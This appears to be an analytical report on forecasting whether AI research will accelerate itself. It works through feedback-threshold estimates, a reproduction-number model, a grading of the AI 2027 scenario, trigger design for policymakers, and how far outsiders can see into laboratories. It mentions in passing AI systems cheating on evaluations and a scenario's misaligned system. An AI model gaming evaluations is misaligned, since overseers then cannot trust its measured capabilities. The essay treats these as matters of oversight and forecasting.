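- **Return to research:** how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so a 10 percent increase in effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency by about 10 percent.
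- **Effect on capability:** how much better algorithms raise the ECI. A 10 percent improvement adds about 0.65 points.
- **Effect on research:** how much each extra ECI point raises research productivity. This is the least certain of the three.

Suppose a company permanently increases its research effort by 10 percent, and each ECI point raises research productivity by 9 percent. The extra research produces better algorithms that add 0.65 points, which raises research effort by almost 6 percent more. The next round adds between 3 and 4 percent, and the rounds keep shrinking, bringing the total increase in research effort to about 24 percent. If each point raised productivity by about 15 percent instead, every round would be as large as the one before, and above that threshold the feedback would sustain itself.

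The 9 percent in this example is the paper's rough estimate. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. The company's models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. If research is less than twice as fast, as the August Risk Report suggests, the return is below 4.5 percent a point.

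This result is evidence for the continue class over one in which AI research accelerates by itself. In the example, feedback below the threshold more than doubled the effect of the company's investment, so the result is also consistent with a more modest acceleration.

The estimate is also an average over more than a year, and the return has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be 19 percent, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a return of 9 percent would exceed it. But if research effort, rather than algorithmic efficiency, has been growing tenfold a year, the threshold rises to about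 32 percent. That is possible, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". The evidence therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 less likely but has little bearing on 2027.

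An acceleration might also be limited to "narrow" abilities. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and those abilities are useful for improving AI. Research on algorithms could therefore speed up while AI's ability to run a business improved at the old rate. To detect this, forecasters should track the two kinds of ability separately rather than rely on a combined score.

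### Why the slope of a curve is not enough

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by another route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = share of the benefit that reaches the next system × AI's potential benefit to research / increase in difficulty

For example, suppose an extra point of capability could make research 10 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that benefit gets through testing and review, and each point makes further progress 8 percent harder. The number is 0.6 × 10 / 8 = 0.75, so improvements shrink from one generation to the next. If the company reviews the AI's work more efficiently and 90 percent of the benefit gets through, the number rises to about 1.1 and improvements grow, even though the model is no more intelligent than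 before.

Fast progress is therefore a poor sign of self-amplification. A company can progress quickly by spending more while its reproduction number stays below 1. The number can also pass 1 with little visible effect at first. In Burtsev's model, if the number is 1.2 and each new system takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company does, and by then it would be late to start preparing.

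One company's figures can also be misleading about the whole industry. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements at each contribute another 0.4 at the other through published papers, tools and staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, although neither company would reach it alone. Anthropic's index alone therefore can't establish whether AI development as a whole amplifies itself.

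Forecasters can also track the length of each generation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Growth becomes infinite only if the time around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Generations that keep halving in length would fit that pattern, while generations that each take six months would count against it, even if each were a larger improvement than the last. Outsiders can observe release dates, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it.

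### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also compare events with a detailed story. The AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027* and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace. A preliminary grading in July 2026 put the pace at about 75 percent. The increase might reflect faster progress, or only that the newly gradable predictions were easier.

A forecaster can't simply stretch the scenario's timeline to match slower progress, because its pace is not constant. Its most dramatic months depend on AI taking over AI research, and the grade for 2025 covers the period before that happens. Real progress could follow the early chapters at three quarters of their speed and never reach the later ones. If the pace were constant, the dates would be easy to adjust. The leading company faces its decision about a misaligned system roughly 30 months after the scenario's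 publication in April 2025. At 75 percent of the pace, that would take 40 months and happen in August 2028, and at 65 percent it would happen in early 2029.

A grade also measures only how well one path fits. Suppose *AI 2027* implied a gain of 20 points on some index in a year when the actual gain was 13. Progress would be at 65 percent of the pace it predicted, but at 93 percent of the pace of a plain continuation that predicted 14 points, so the continuation would fit much better. To learn which class is under way, forecasters would have to grade every path in a set on the same predictions, preferably using graders who didn't write the paths.

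The grades are evidence against a stall and against the exact dates in *AI 2027*, but they are consistent with both a slower takeoff and continued steady progress. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues.

### Triggers and their fine print

Sarma and colleagues propose reconsidering plans that assume AGI is distant if AI either autonomously completes software projects of several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers are relevant because long autonomous projects and automated research are more likely in the accelerate class than in the others.

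Evidence from 2026 shows how hard these triggers are to apply. Of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, one is far below two working weeks (80 hours), one is slightly below, and one is well above. The trigger for research is equally ambiguous. If "substantially automated" means that AI collaborates, Anthropic had passed the 50 percent threshold by August, with a figure above 90 percent. If it means that AI leads, the company was about halfway to the threshold, and if it means that AI works alone, the figure was zero.

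Officials could remove much of this ambiguity by specifying the details in advance. A better trigger might require an independent evaluator to find that a model completes 80-hour projects at least 80 percent of the time, with cheating counted as failure. Officials would also have to accept some false alarms. For the index described earlier, with its 2-point errors, a trigger set at a measured gain of 10 points in six months would go off about 14 percent of the time when progress continued at its usual rate. It would catch 92 percent of doublings in that rate, but it would also go off for 92 percent of 7-point jumps.

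A second reading can help to distinguish a permanent doubling of the rate from a jump. A measured gain of more than 10 points over the following six months has about a 92 percent chance if the rate has doubled, and about a 14 percent chance after a jump. Officials could therefore start cheap preparations, such as hiring evaluators, at the first alarm and wait for the second reading before they commit to expensive ones. If the acceleration is fast, however, waiting would leave them less time to prepare.

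Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. People argue about what a threshold means as soon as a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues see indicators as mainly useful for regular assessment and a shared vocabulary. Their description of how governments have behaved is fair, but an official who commits to nothing in advance can always find a reason to wait for more data. A commitment to hold a review within a month of a threshold being crossed would avoid both an automatic response and an indefinite delay.

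### What outsiders can't see

All these indicators may fail if a jump happens inside a laboratory. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 7 extra points in January, and the company uses it only for its own research until July. For six months the public index shows nothing unusual. In July it rises by 14 points, which a jump or a doubled rate of progress would explain equally well. By then the company may have used the model to build a better one.

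Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and says that measuring this requires direct evidence from within the companies. Sarma and colleagues also think that the laboratories are best placed to track automation, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But a company that publishes its figures when others don't may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues suggest solving this through voluntary industry commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

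Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most, including how fast algorithms improve inside each company, how companies split research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances come from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would show whether a shortage of computing power is likely to slow automated research.

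Independent evaluators can see more than the public, but on terms that the companies set. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. An evaluator who found signs of a jump in such information might be unable to report it. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
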